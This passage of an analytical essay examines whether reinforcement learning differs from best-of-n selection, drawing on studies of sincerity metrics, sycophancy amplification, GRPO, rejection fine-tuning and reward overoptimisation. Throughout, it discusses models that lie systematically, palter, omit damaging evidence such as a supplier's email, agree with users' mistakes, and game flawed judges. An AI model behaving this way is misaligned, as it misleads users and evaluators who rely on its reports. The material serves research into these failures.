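Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

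Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it denies the first two and affirms the others, r is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01, because its claims depend just as closely on its beliefs. An r close to +1 means the model is sincere, while an r close to −1 means it is systematically lying. If it affirms the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims have no linear relation to its beliefs.

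The formula doesn't include accuracy. A model that sincerely repeats its own mistakes has a low index, just as a soil scientist can honestly report a false positive. The index also describes a set of claims, so it can't show that any single sample is insincere. If the model affirms everything, y doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined.

Randomness raises the index too. Suppose the supplement company has many studies, and the model's credence that a study supports the claim is 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half. If a single sample says yes with a probability equal to the credence, r is 0.6 and the index is 0.4, though the model isn't indifferent to the truth in any ordinary sense. The index also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An answer that omits the damaging email from the supplier dispute could pass because every claim it makes matches what the model believes.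 Liang and colleagues call using literally true statements to mislead "paltering", and count it separately.

### What the samples share

Suppose 100 separate experts each had an 80 percent chance of being right about the study, and their errors were independent. Starting from even odds, if 80 of them said no and 20 said yes, the odds in favour of no would be 4⁶⁰ to one, or more than a trillion trillion trillion to one.

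The same split among 100 samples does not support that conclusion. The samples are independent in that each is a fresh draw, so 1 − 0.8ⁿ correctly gives the chance that a selector finds a yes. They also show how often the model answers yes, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. But if the model has learned to misread the kind of statistical test that the study used, the error can affect every sample. A thousand more draws would make the estimate more precise without correcting the misreading, which limits what an evaluator can learn about the study from the rejected samples.

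Still, a hundred samples are more than one opinion repeated. Smolin and Wilder found variation between pieces of reasoning, so some samples may avoid a mistake that others make. But on the same case, answers given after one piece of reasoning also helped to predict answers given after another, though usually less well than they predicted answers given after the same reasoning. The samples therefore fall somewhere between a single witness and a panel of separate experts, and where they fall probably depends on whether the model's errors come from its reasoning or from what it had already learned.

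### Who is speaking

Whether a sample is sincere depends on whose belief it should match. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss several candidates for what has a language model's mental states, if anything does. These include the model itself, the virtual instance (the model as it runs in a single conversation), and a persona (a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, that can appear in many conversations at once). Chalmers favours an entity tied to the thread of a conversation.

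If each conversation has its own speaker, the 100 samples have 100 speakers, and the 20 who say yes may all be sincere. Best-of-n most resembles expert shopping on this reading. If the model is the speaker in every conversation, it is contradicting itself. Beckmann and Butlin argue that one persona could hold contradictory beliefs in different conversations, much as a person can believe different things at different times. But in their example two users have told the persona conflicting things, whereas the 100 samples all began from the same prompt. A person who kept changing her answer without learning anything new would seem undecided.

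Even if every sample is sincere, the answers that reach the evaluator may not follow the model's belief. On the company's mixed set of studies, single samples gave an index of 0.4. With the same weights, best-of-16 and a judge that favours yes return a yes for 97 percent of the studies the model rates at 0.2 and practically all of those it rates at 0.8. The correlation between the model's credence and the returned claim falls to 0.12, and the index rises to 0.88.

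This is a reason to attribute the insincerity to the whole system. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) imagine a company spokesperson who says something she believes but other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, although she has not. They worry that a complex AI system could likewise produce falsehoods without any identifiable part asserting something it disbelieves, and so without violating a rule that requires honesty. They therefore define an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. A more exact version of the definition depends on whether the statement would change with the facts or only with what benefits the speaker. The best-of-16 system answers yes almost regardless of the study, so its false yeses are close to lies in this sense.

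Looking at the whole system also suits the evaluator, who has to decide whether to rely on its output. But the spokesperson's colleagues know the truth, whereas the selector may lack that information. A reward model that favours confident prose, for example, may carry no information about the study. The system's index of 0.88 depends on treating the model's belief as the system's own.

The alternative is to attribute the insincerity to the company that owns the selector. It chose the judge, set n and decided to discard the other answers, much as a litigant decides which experts to call. Evans and colleagues would hold either developers or users responsible for negligent falsehoods, depending on who caused them. This approach works even if models have no beliefs, so it should appeal to those who define a model's bullshit by its designers' intent. It also puts the duty on someone a court can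 question, as Posner's proposal does for expert shopping.

However, the owner may be sincere too, since a company that trusts its reward model and never reads the rejected samples may believe every answer it passes on. Negligence is then a better charge than lying. Evans and colleagues call a false statement negligent if it was unacceptably likely to be false and the AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A similar test for the owner would depend on what it could have found out, and in the supplement example the software had already generated the negative answers.

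## The case that reinforcement learning is also only selection

There is a serious argument that reinforcement learning, although it changes a model's weights, changes the model's answers in the same way that selection does. On this view, training makes some of the initial policy's answers more common and others rarer, without adding new ones. If this is right, the change in weights does not separate reinforcement learning from expert shopping, because the evaluator sees only the answers. The case rests on a short piece of mathematics and a series of experiments, mostly on mathematics and programming problems.

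### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers often want a model to score well without moving too far from the initial policy, so they subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the score. Write π₀ for the initial policy, π for a candidate policy and r(y) for the judge's score of answer y. For a given prompt, the aim is to choose the π that maximizes

E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of answers drawn from π. The number β sets the strength of optimization: when it is small the penalty dominates and π stays close to π₀, and when it is large the score dominates. The solution is

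π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^{βr(y)} / Z,

where Z is the average of e^{βr} over the initial policy's answers and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β)[log Z + log π*(y) − log π₀(y)]. When this replaces r in the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*).

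The first part is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is better than every other policy.

The solution multiplies each answer's initial probability by e^{βr}/Z, much as best-of-n multiplies it by n × Qⁿ⁻¹. An answer that started with zero probability still has zero, however high its score. In the contract example, where 5 percent of the model's draws are yes, suppose yes scores 1 and no scores 0. With β at 3.09, the optimal policy produces yes 54 percent of the time, the same as best-of-15. With only two possible scores, every n has a β that exactly reproduces the best-of-n results.

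With more than two scores, a slightly different selector can come arbitrarily close to π*. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* describes a procedure that draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^{βr}, instead of always taking the top one. Its KL divergence from π* shrinks in proportion to 1/n and, if scores lie between 0 and 1, is at most sinh²(β/2)/n, or about 0.05 nats for β = 3 and n = 100. Someone reading a single answer could hardly tell whether it came from an ideally trained model or from a selector working with an untrained one. This is probably the best argument for the view, since the selector cannot have taught the model anything.

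### How closely ordinary best-of-n matches

Ordinary best-of-n depends only on how the answers rank, whereas π* also depends on how far apart their scores are. If the judge doubled the gap between the best answer and the rest, best-of-n would return the same answers, but π* would shift further towards the best one. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out when the two methods agree exactly for a single output with continuous scores. The multipliers match only if e^{βr} is proportional to Qⁿ⁻¹, so the score has to be a scaled logarithm of the answer's quantile, plus a constant. There is no particular reason for a real reward model's scores to follow that pattern.

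For long answers the match is more general but looser. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that best-of-n approaches the optimal policy as answers get longer, provided that n equals e raised to the permitted KL divergence. They assumed that the model draws every token independently and that the reward is the sum of scores for individual tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of the preceding text. In their theorem, the divergence between the two methods divided by the answer's length goes to zero, so the total divergence can still grow. The theorem also needs an enormous n. If the permitted divergence is 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token answer is allowed 30 nats, which would require about ten trillion draws.

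Some experimental evidence also supports the match. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers drew 8,192 answers per prompt and reweighted them exponentially using an imperfect reward model's scores. The gains in true quality followed the same curve as with best-of-n. But the researchers didn't train a model in this test, so it compares two ways of selecting answers.

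The methods differ most on rare answers. Best-of-n can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of n, but the exponential formula has no such ceiling. If βr is 20 higher for a one-in-a-million answer than for all the others, the formula raises that answer's probability to 99.8 percent. A selector would have to draw around a million answers to do the same. Ideal training is therefore equivalent to selection with an unlimited n, while in practice n is often 16 or 64.

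### When an unwanted trait grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use the exponential formula to predict which behaviours training will amplify. Let g(y) measure some trait of an answer, for example 1 if it endorses a user's mistake and 0 if it does not. The average of g then changes by

Cov(g, e^{βr}) / Z under ideal reinforcement learning, and

n × Cov(g, Qⁿ⁻¹) under best-of-n,

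where Cov is the covariance among the initial policy's answers. Both formulas come from the same simple fact. If a method multiplies each answer's probability by some weight w, the new average of g is the old average of g × w. Since w averages 1, the difference between the new and old averages of g is the covariance of g and w. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to go with a high weight.

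For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change under reinforcement learning becomes

p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p₁ and p₀ are the initial shares of answers with and without the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^{βr} in the two groups.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees in 20 percent of draws and corrects the user in 80 percent. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is charming and scores 4. Agreement averages 0.4 and correction averages 1, so the judge appears to favor correction. Under weak optimization, at β = 0.25, agreement falls slightly, to 19 percent. At β = 1, however, m₁ is 6.36, m₀ is 2.72 and Z is 3.45, so agreement rises by 0.16 × 3.64/3.45, or 17 points, to 37 percent. At β = 2 it reaches 91 percent. Best-of-n shows a similar pattern, with agreement falling to 8 percent with 4 draws,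 then rising to 28 percent with 16 and 73 percent with 64. This happens because charming answers make up 2 percent of draws, and one is selected whenever any appear.

The factor p₁p₀ is close to zero when the initial policy almost always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is practically immune to this amplification. This holds under moderate optimization, but a large enough reward gap can still amplify a rare answer, as when the one-in-a-million answer rose to 99.8 percent.

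They also derive the smallest correction to the judge that would stop agreement from rising, a penalty of (1/β) log(m₁/m₀) on each agreeing answer. In the example at β = 1, the penalty is 0.85 and would bring agreement back to exactly 20 percent. If training only selects, repairing the judge is enough. But they have not tested this penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

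Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistake to each, such as a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As predicted, increasing the number of draws in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. A model trained with it was more sycophantic than the version it started from, which fits the theory but doesn't show that reweighting was the cause.

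### Evidence from reasoning tasks

Researchers have tested the selection view more directly on problems where a program can check the answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If training taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should score higher than its initial policy however large k is.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage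 points higher before training than after. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On an easier set of school mathematics, the initial model solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained sound reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because the code had to pass a series of tests. The researchers then measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the initial model, and found that they resembled the answers the initial model was most likely to write, but they checked only two problems. By contrast,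 a model that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning outperformed its initial version at every number of attempts they tested.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked individual questions instead of averages. They counted a question as within a model's reach if at least one of its sampled answers, usually thousands, passed the check. The second release of ProRL, a small model given unusually long reinforcement learning, kept 2,388 of the questions within its initial version's reach, lost 175 and gained 48. All eight models they compared lost more questions than they gained. These totals combine varied results, as three of their puzzle tasks show.

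| Task | Attempts per question | Solved by the initial model | Solved by ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Graph colouring with 20 vertices | 1 | 0% | 88% |
| | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |

The first task looks like pure selection, since ProRL produces right away the answers its initial model finds with enough attempts. In the second, training left the model unable to find some solutions it could find before. The third is harder to classify, because the initial model can solve most of the puzzles, but so rarely that few people would ever see it do so.

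Wu and colleagues also measured how much a model's final answers varied over 32 attempts at the same question. The entropy of the answers, which is zero if they all agree and rises as they vary more, fell from 1.30 to 0.66 after ProRL's training. It fell for every trained model on every benchmark, even though some models, including ProRL, became less certain about individual tokens. Someone who samples a trained model repeatedly will therefore see less disagreement than with its initial version.

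Selection also seems to describe much of what happens within an answer. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of trained and initial models at each position in answers written by the trained models. The two distributions were nearly identical at more than 83 percent of positions with DAPO, a training method that has no KL penalty, and at over 98 percent with SimpleRL, a more constrained method. Where the models clearly diverged, only about 5 percent of the DAPO model's most likely tokens had an initial probability below 0.01, and almost none of the SimpleRL model's did. More than 80 percent of the DAPO model's most likely tokens at these positions had already been among the initial model's top three.

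These few changes account for most of the improvement. Meng and colleagues let the initial model write the answers but inserted the SimpleRL model's choices at points where the two diverged. Changing about 38 tokens per answer this way raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 8 to over 25 percent, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the initial model's tokens into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to about 8 percent.

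### What "already in the support" rules out

The support of a policy is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. As Wu and colleagues note, the function that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token at least a tiny chance, so every finite text is in the support unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues concede that, with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Defenders of the selection view can therefore say that training only makes more use of answers already in the support, but this is true of almost any change to a language model.

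The exponential formula doesn't limit which policies can count as reweightings either. For any policy π that gives every text some probability, setting the score to r(y) = (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) makes the formula return π itself. With a suitable judge, training that turned an honest model into one that habitually lies would count as reweighting, as long as the honest model had given each lie some tiny probability.

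Whether a selector could have found an answer depends on how rare that answer was before training. Yue and colleagues' initial models found solutions within 128 or 1,024 draws, which supports the selection account. The token-level results support it less than they seem to, because small changes multiply over a long answer. Suppose training makes a token three times as likely at each of 38 positions and changes nothing else. Even if every token was plausible beforehand, the whole answer becomes 3³⁸, or about a billion billion, times as likely, which is far beyond best-of-n with any feasible n. The initial model may well reach the same conclusion by other routes, so this does not prove that training taught it anything. But plausible steps are not enough to show that a selector could have found the result. Similarly, a litigant could find a helpful expert by consulting twenty, but if the same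 testimony would have taken a billion billion honest consultations, the expert was more likely coached. Meng and colleagues themselves warn that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may be important, since the stronger DAPO model made more of them.

Some of the evidence for selection also counts against the exact formula. If the judge gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, the formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, which is never below 1. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k then cannot fall for any k. So when a trained model falls behind its initial version at large k, or loses 175 questions and gains 48, training has done something other than ideal reweighting.

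The likely reason is that the formula treats each prompt separately, as if training could adjust the answers to one question and leave all the others alone. Shapira and colleagues state this idealization openly. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive what one small training step on answer y to problem x does to answer y′ to a different problem x′:

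change in log π(y′|x′) ≈ η × K × A.

Here η is the size of the step, and A is positive if the score favours y and negative if it counts against y. K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the weights, and is zero if the problems do not interact. When Nguyen and colleagues trained small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, the models became less likely to produce correct solutions they had found before training. Pass@256 fell below its initial level after about 300 steps, and the drops were strongly correlated with this interference between problems. Training mostly reinforced solutions to problems the models could already solve easily, and the models became worse at harder ones.

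Reinforcement learning on questions about suppliers could change a model's answers about sleep supplements, even though no judge ever scored those answers. Best-of-n cannot do this. A selector that favours confident answers about suppliers affects the supplement answers only if someone runs it on those too.

A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent such side effects. When Yue and colleagues added a small one to their training, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. Many of the methods in these experiments have no penalty, so the exponential formula isn't the solution to their objective.

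### From mathematics to honesty

Even if reinforcement learning only selects among mathematical solutions the initial model could already produce, its effect on a model's honesty might go beyond selection. Finding a hard proof among the initial model's samples is informative because such proofs are difficult to produce. But almost any model will sometimes falsely say yes to the supplement company, so finding those answers in its early samples is weak evidence about whether later training taught it to misreport what it believes.

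The scores also differ. A program that checks a sum rewards the right answer, so a model that reports its best estimate will usually do well. A judge trained on human preferences may reward an answer the model represents as false, which creates pressure for the model's reports to differ from its beliefs. The mathematics experiments mostly lack that pressure, and none of them measured beliefs.

Sincerity also depends on how closely a model's claims match its beliefs across many questions, and reweighting alone can damage that. On the supplement company's mixed set of studies, best-of-16 raised the Bullshit Index from 0.4 to 0.88. Suppose ideal training gave the model the same distribution of answers that best-of-16 had returned. Training would only have reweighted answers the model already gave, but the index would now be 0.88 even with one answer drawn per question, and there would be no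 selector to turn off to bring it back down.

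## What changes when training updates the weights

Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, so someone who stops using it gets the initial policy back. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, which has three effects that best-of-n lacks. The changes persist when a user draws a single answer. They compound, because each round of training starts from the previous round's model. They also transfer, because the same weights produce responses to prompts for which the judge never scored an answer. Together, these effects can make an answer common even if best-of-n would not have found it with any practical number of samples.

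### One round, then twenty

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the software draws a group of answers, say eight, and a judge scores them. The software then subtracts the group's average from each score. If one answer is right and scores 1 while the other seven score 0, the average is 0.125, so the right answer gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. An update to the weights makes answers with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely. If all eight scores are equal, every number is zero and the group has no effect.

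Best-of-8 would return the right answer and leave the model alone. In training, the software draws the next group from the changed model.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in a million draws, and the judge scores it above all others. Best-of-64 sampling returns that answer in about 0.006 percent of runs, no matter how many runs came before. If the answer is sampled during training and each round doubles its odds, 20 rounds multiply the odds by 2²⁰, about 1.05 million. A single draw then produces the answer 51 percent of the time.

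A training run of 200 rounds with 512 draws each has only about a 10 percent chance of producing a one-in-a-million answer even once, if nothing else makes the answer more likely. If the answer has to turn up again each time before its probability doubles, the whole process takes about two million draws on average, half of them before the first appearance. But the developer makes these draws only once, during training. A selector would need about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of finding the answer, and would need that many again each time someone asked the question.

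Training can amplify more common traits without such luck. In the supplier dispute, 2 percent of answers omit the damaging email. If each round of training doubled the odds of an omission, that share would rise to 57 percent after six rounds and 95 percent after ten.

### Compounding and transfer in a puzzle world

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied these effects in small language models they trained from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, the player has to open a locked chest to leave a room. The key usually works, but it fails at random a fifth of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open the chest. For most of the rules they tested, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch. The researchers varied how often the training games included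 a switch after two failures, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for leaving the room in time.

The results were nearly all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine test rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could estimate a run's chances before it started by using the initial model's probabilities to calculate how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched and won. One run in ten succeeded with about 10 such groups, half with 35, and nine in ten with 80. The threshold of 35 groups, where half the runs succeeded, is specific to this puzzle world and training method.

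When the training games showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training cut the model's small initial probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key. But at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded when the researchers gave them four or eight times as many attempts.

One experiment tested compounding by spending the same budget either on one long run or on several shorter ones that each began from the initial model. The long run succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. At least one of the shorter runs succeeded in 7 of 10 trials when there were two, 5 of 10 when there were four, and 3 of 10 when there were eight. Each fresh start discarded progress that had not yet become visible. Best-of-n is the extreme case because it makes a fresh start with every question.

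In the clearest example of transfer, one run never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had apparently learned to switch tools after the usual one fails, a general skill it picked up from its successes on other rules. A model can therefore start giving an answer that it never gave a judge during training.

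Skills can also transfer from short problems to long ones. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on single steps of unfamiliar algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, of attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70 percent, the model solves 16.8 percent. Actual success rates on the longer problems correlated with the products of the single-step rates, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues also found that training could raise the average reward while weakening particular skills.

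### Selection with memory

Rejection fine-tuning lies between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Developers sample answers from a model, keep those that pass a check, and train the model to imitate them. They can stop after one round or repeat the process with the improved model.

Suppose a model could perfectly imitate its own best-of-2 answers. The next round would pick the better of two answers that were each already the better of two, which is the same as best-of-4 from the original model. After 20 rounds, it would be the same as best-of-1,048,576, and a single draw would produce the one-in-a-million answer 65 percent of the time. Real rejection fine-tuning falls short of this because it works from a limited sample, and the model can't imitate a rare answer that doesn't appear in it.

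*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared rejection fine-tuning with GRPO on artificial counting problems, using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompts and answer checker. GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher, even though Chaudhry tuned the settings only for rejection fine-tuning. On one set of prompts, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of sampling from the improved model recovered 3.2 of them. That gain is uncertain, because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by 2.3 points. GRPO drew new samples 300 times. Chaudhry cites other studies in which rejection fine-tuning nearly matched GRPO when it resampled at every step, so much of the gap could come from how often each method samples from the current model.

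GRPO training mainly improved the models' performance on a single attempt, raising accuracy on one random draw from 42.5 percent to between 70 and 77 percent. With 64 attempts per problem, the initial model could already solve 98 percent of a set of 100 problems, and the trained models solved about 96 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports a similar trade-off, with first-attempt accuracy up by about two points and success within 64 attempts down by about three. In these cases, training mostly made the models more likely to produce on the first attempt answers that selection could already find among many samples from the initial model.

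### New procedures in a rewrite grammar

The strongest evidence that training can reach further comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They built an artificial language that let them check every step a model took. It has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one or more fixed strings. For example, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd* and *s* to *iq*. A contraction reverses an expansion, so *ndiq* becomes *qiq*, then *qs*, then *a*.

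The researchers trained a small model from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. They then gave it expanded words and rewarded it for reducing each one to the letter it came from. The model had only 256 tokens for its answer. A solution made of single contractions just fits within that limit at the first of five difficulty levels. Each higher level adds one step, so the model needs a shortcut. A macro contraction performs several successive steps at once, such as turning qiq directly into a. A parallel contraction performs independent steps together, such as turning ndiq into qs. The initial training data contained neither kind of shortcut.

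Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 62.5 percent of the first-level test problems within 1,024 attempts each, and none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. Having no successes in 32,768 draws is still consistent with an average success rate of around one in 11,000, but at that rate a selector drawing a few hundred answers would be unlikely to find a solution. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although training had included only the three easier levels.

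Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving it. Abdulsalam and colleagues tracked the individual steps in the model's solutions during training. Early in GRPO training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became more common later. The model produced new macros throughout training, but by the end it was mostly reusing earlier ones. Rejection fine-tuning also produced some valid shortcuts, along with many invalid ones.

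The shortcuts depended on what the model had learned in its initial training. When that training data contained few runs of consecutive contractions, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros. Adding more contractions without putting more of them in sequence did not help. Reinforcement learning seems to have built the new procedures from weak tendencies the model already had.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logical operations meaningless names and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. A 128-token limit again made shortcuts necessary. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved a circuit within 1,024 attempts at four difficulty levels beyond the limit. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at those levels within 16 attempts, and every solution used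 at least one valid shortcut.

| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorized the shortcuts as fixed strings. What it learned transferred to the third shortcut, which also removes an expression with a constant value, but not to the fourth, which works differently.

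### Learning from the rejected answers

Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the advantage over rejection fine-tuning to GRPO's use of failures. Suppose that in a group of G answers, s succeed and the rest fail. A certain trait appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. GRPO pushes the trait up or down according to the sign of

a/s − b/(G − s),

the difference between its frequency among successes and its frequency among failures. Rejection fine-tuning uses only a/s, because it throws the failures away.

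Suppose a model makes an invalid rewrite in 1 percent of its attempts, and in a group of four attempts with two successes, the rewrite happens to appear in one success and one failure. GRPO doesn't change how common the rewrite is, because it appears in the same share of successes and failures (½ − ½ = 0). Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the successes, half of which contain the rewrite, so the rewrite becomes more common. If the rewrite appears in one success and both failures, GRPO makes it less common, while rejection fine-tuning still trains the model to copy it.

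The two methods differ because real training draws only a few answers per prompt and repeatedly trains the model to imitate whatever happened to accompany success. With unlimited fresh samples and tiny updates, these accidents would average out, and Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that the two methods would then push the weights in the same direction.

Learning from failures helps the model identify what the judge rewards, whether or not that is desirable. Suppose one of 64 answers about the supplier dispute omits the email, and the judge gives that answer 1 and the others 0. The omission appears in all of the rewarded answers and none of the failed ones, so the difference between the two shares is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible value. For an opening sentence that all 64 answers share, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. An expert who saw only the reports that lawyers used in court would learn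 roughly what a helpful report looks like. If she also saw the reports they paid for but kept out of court, she could work out which findings to leave out.

### When the behaviour is almost absent

Other studies from 2026 disagree about how far training can go beyond the initial model's usual answers. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue that the limit comes from rewarding only complete success. They trained a Qwen model on one problem from the AIME mathematics competition that it initially solved in 3.9 percent of attempts. With a reward only for the right final answer, its success rate reached 10 percent. When a judge also gave partial credit for intermediate steps, it reached 92 percent.

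Partial credit clearly made training more effective, but this example does not show that it can teach a behaviour the model lacked. The untrained model already gave the right answer in 3.9 percent of draws, so 64 draws would include at least one right answer 92 percent of the time. In a harder test, Clay and colleagues first trained the model away from the right answer until it gave no right answers in 128 attempts. Partial credit then taught it some of the intermediate steps, but it never reached the right final answer.

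In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether models can learn to combine skills they already have. The models learned two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Three small models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions, two Qwen models still solved none. A Gemma model solved 48 percent on a single attempt.

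The training logs explain the difference. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved only 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Best-of-64 with a perfect judge would therefore have solved only 0.3 percent of those prompts, but these rare successes were apparently enough for training to build on. Supplying successful examples before reinforcement learning also worked. After one Qwen model was trained on 100 examples of combined operations, it solved 6 percent of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45 percent.

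*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) fits the selection view better. The researchers taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. A model that knew only one method stayed at 50 to 60 percent accuracy on harder problems after reinforcement learning. One that knew both rose from 47 to 96 percent, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. The researchers saw no new methods emerge. The models also failed to learn to solve chains of problems unless they had seen some two-part chains beforehand.

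This conflicts with the view that training can create new methods, though perhaps less than it seems to. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the initial model had to have practised the right ingredients in sequence. Their task made shortcuts necessary and included easier problems that the model could already sometimes solve, so training had successes to reinforce. If no attempt succeeds, selection fails, and so does training that rewards only complete success. When successes are very rare but do occur, training can accumulate them over many rounds, while a selector has to find a new one for each question.

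### The two methods under the same flawed judge

In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared how best-of-n and reinforcement learning respond to an imperfect judge. They used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, and again treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in true quality followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

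d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the judge and the method. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly further optimization erodes it. Both curves rise and then fall, but because log d grows much more slowly than d, reinforcement learning generally needs far more KL divergence to reach its peak and to decline afterwards. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each update started from the model the previous one had produced.

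Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared the judge's scores with true quality. At first, reinforcement learning improved true quality less than best-of-n did for the same rise in the judge's score, but it later reached a higher peak in true quality. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize. A model can move a long way in directions that don't affect its score, so high KL divergence alone doesn't show that training has corrupted the answers.

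Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeats the finding that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n. Newer experiments have reused the design for best-of-n. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three judges on Gemma models with n up to 405. The judge that gave its own selections the highest scores chose the answers with the lowest true quality. This result supports the warning about flawed judges, but the experiment did not test whether the two methods behave similarly on current models.

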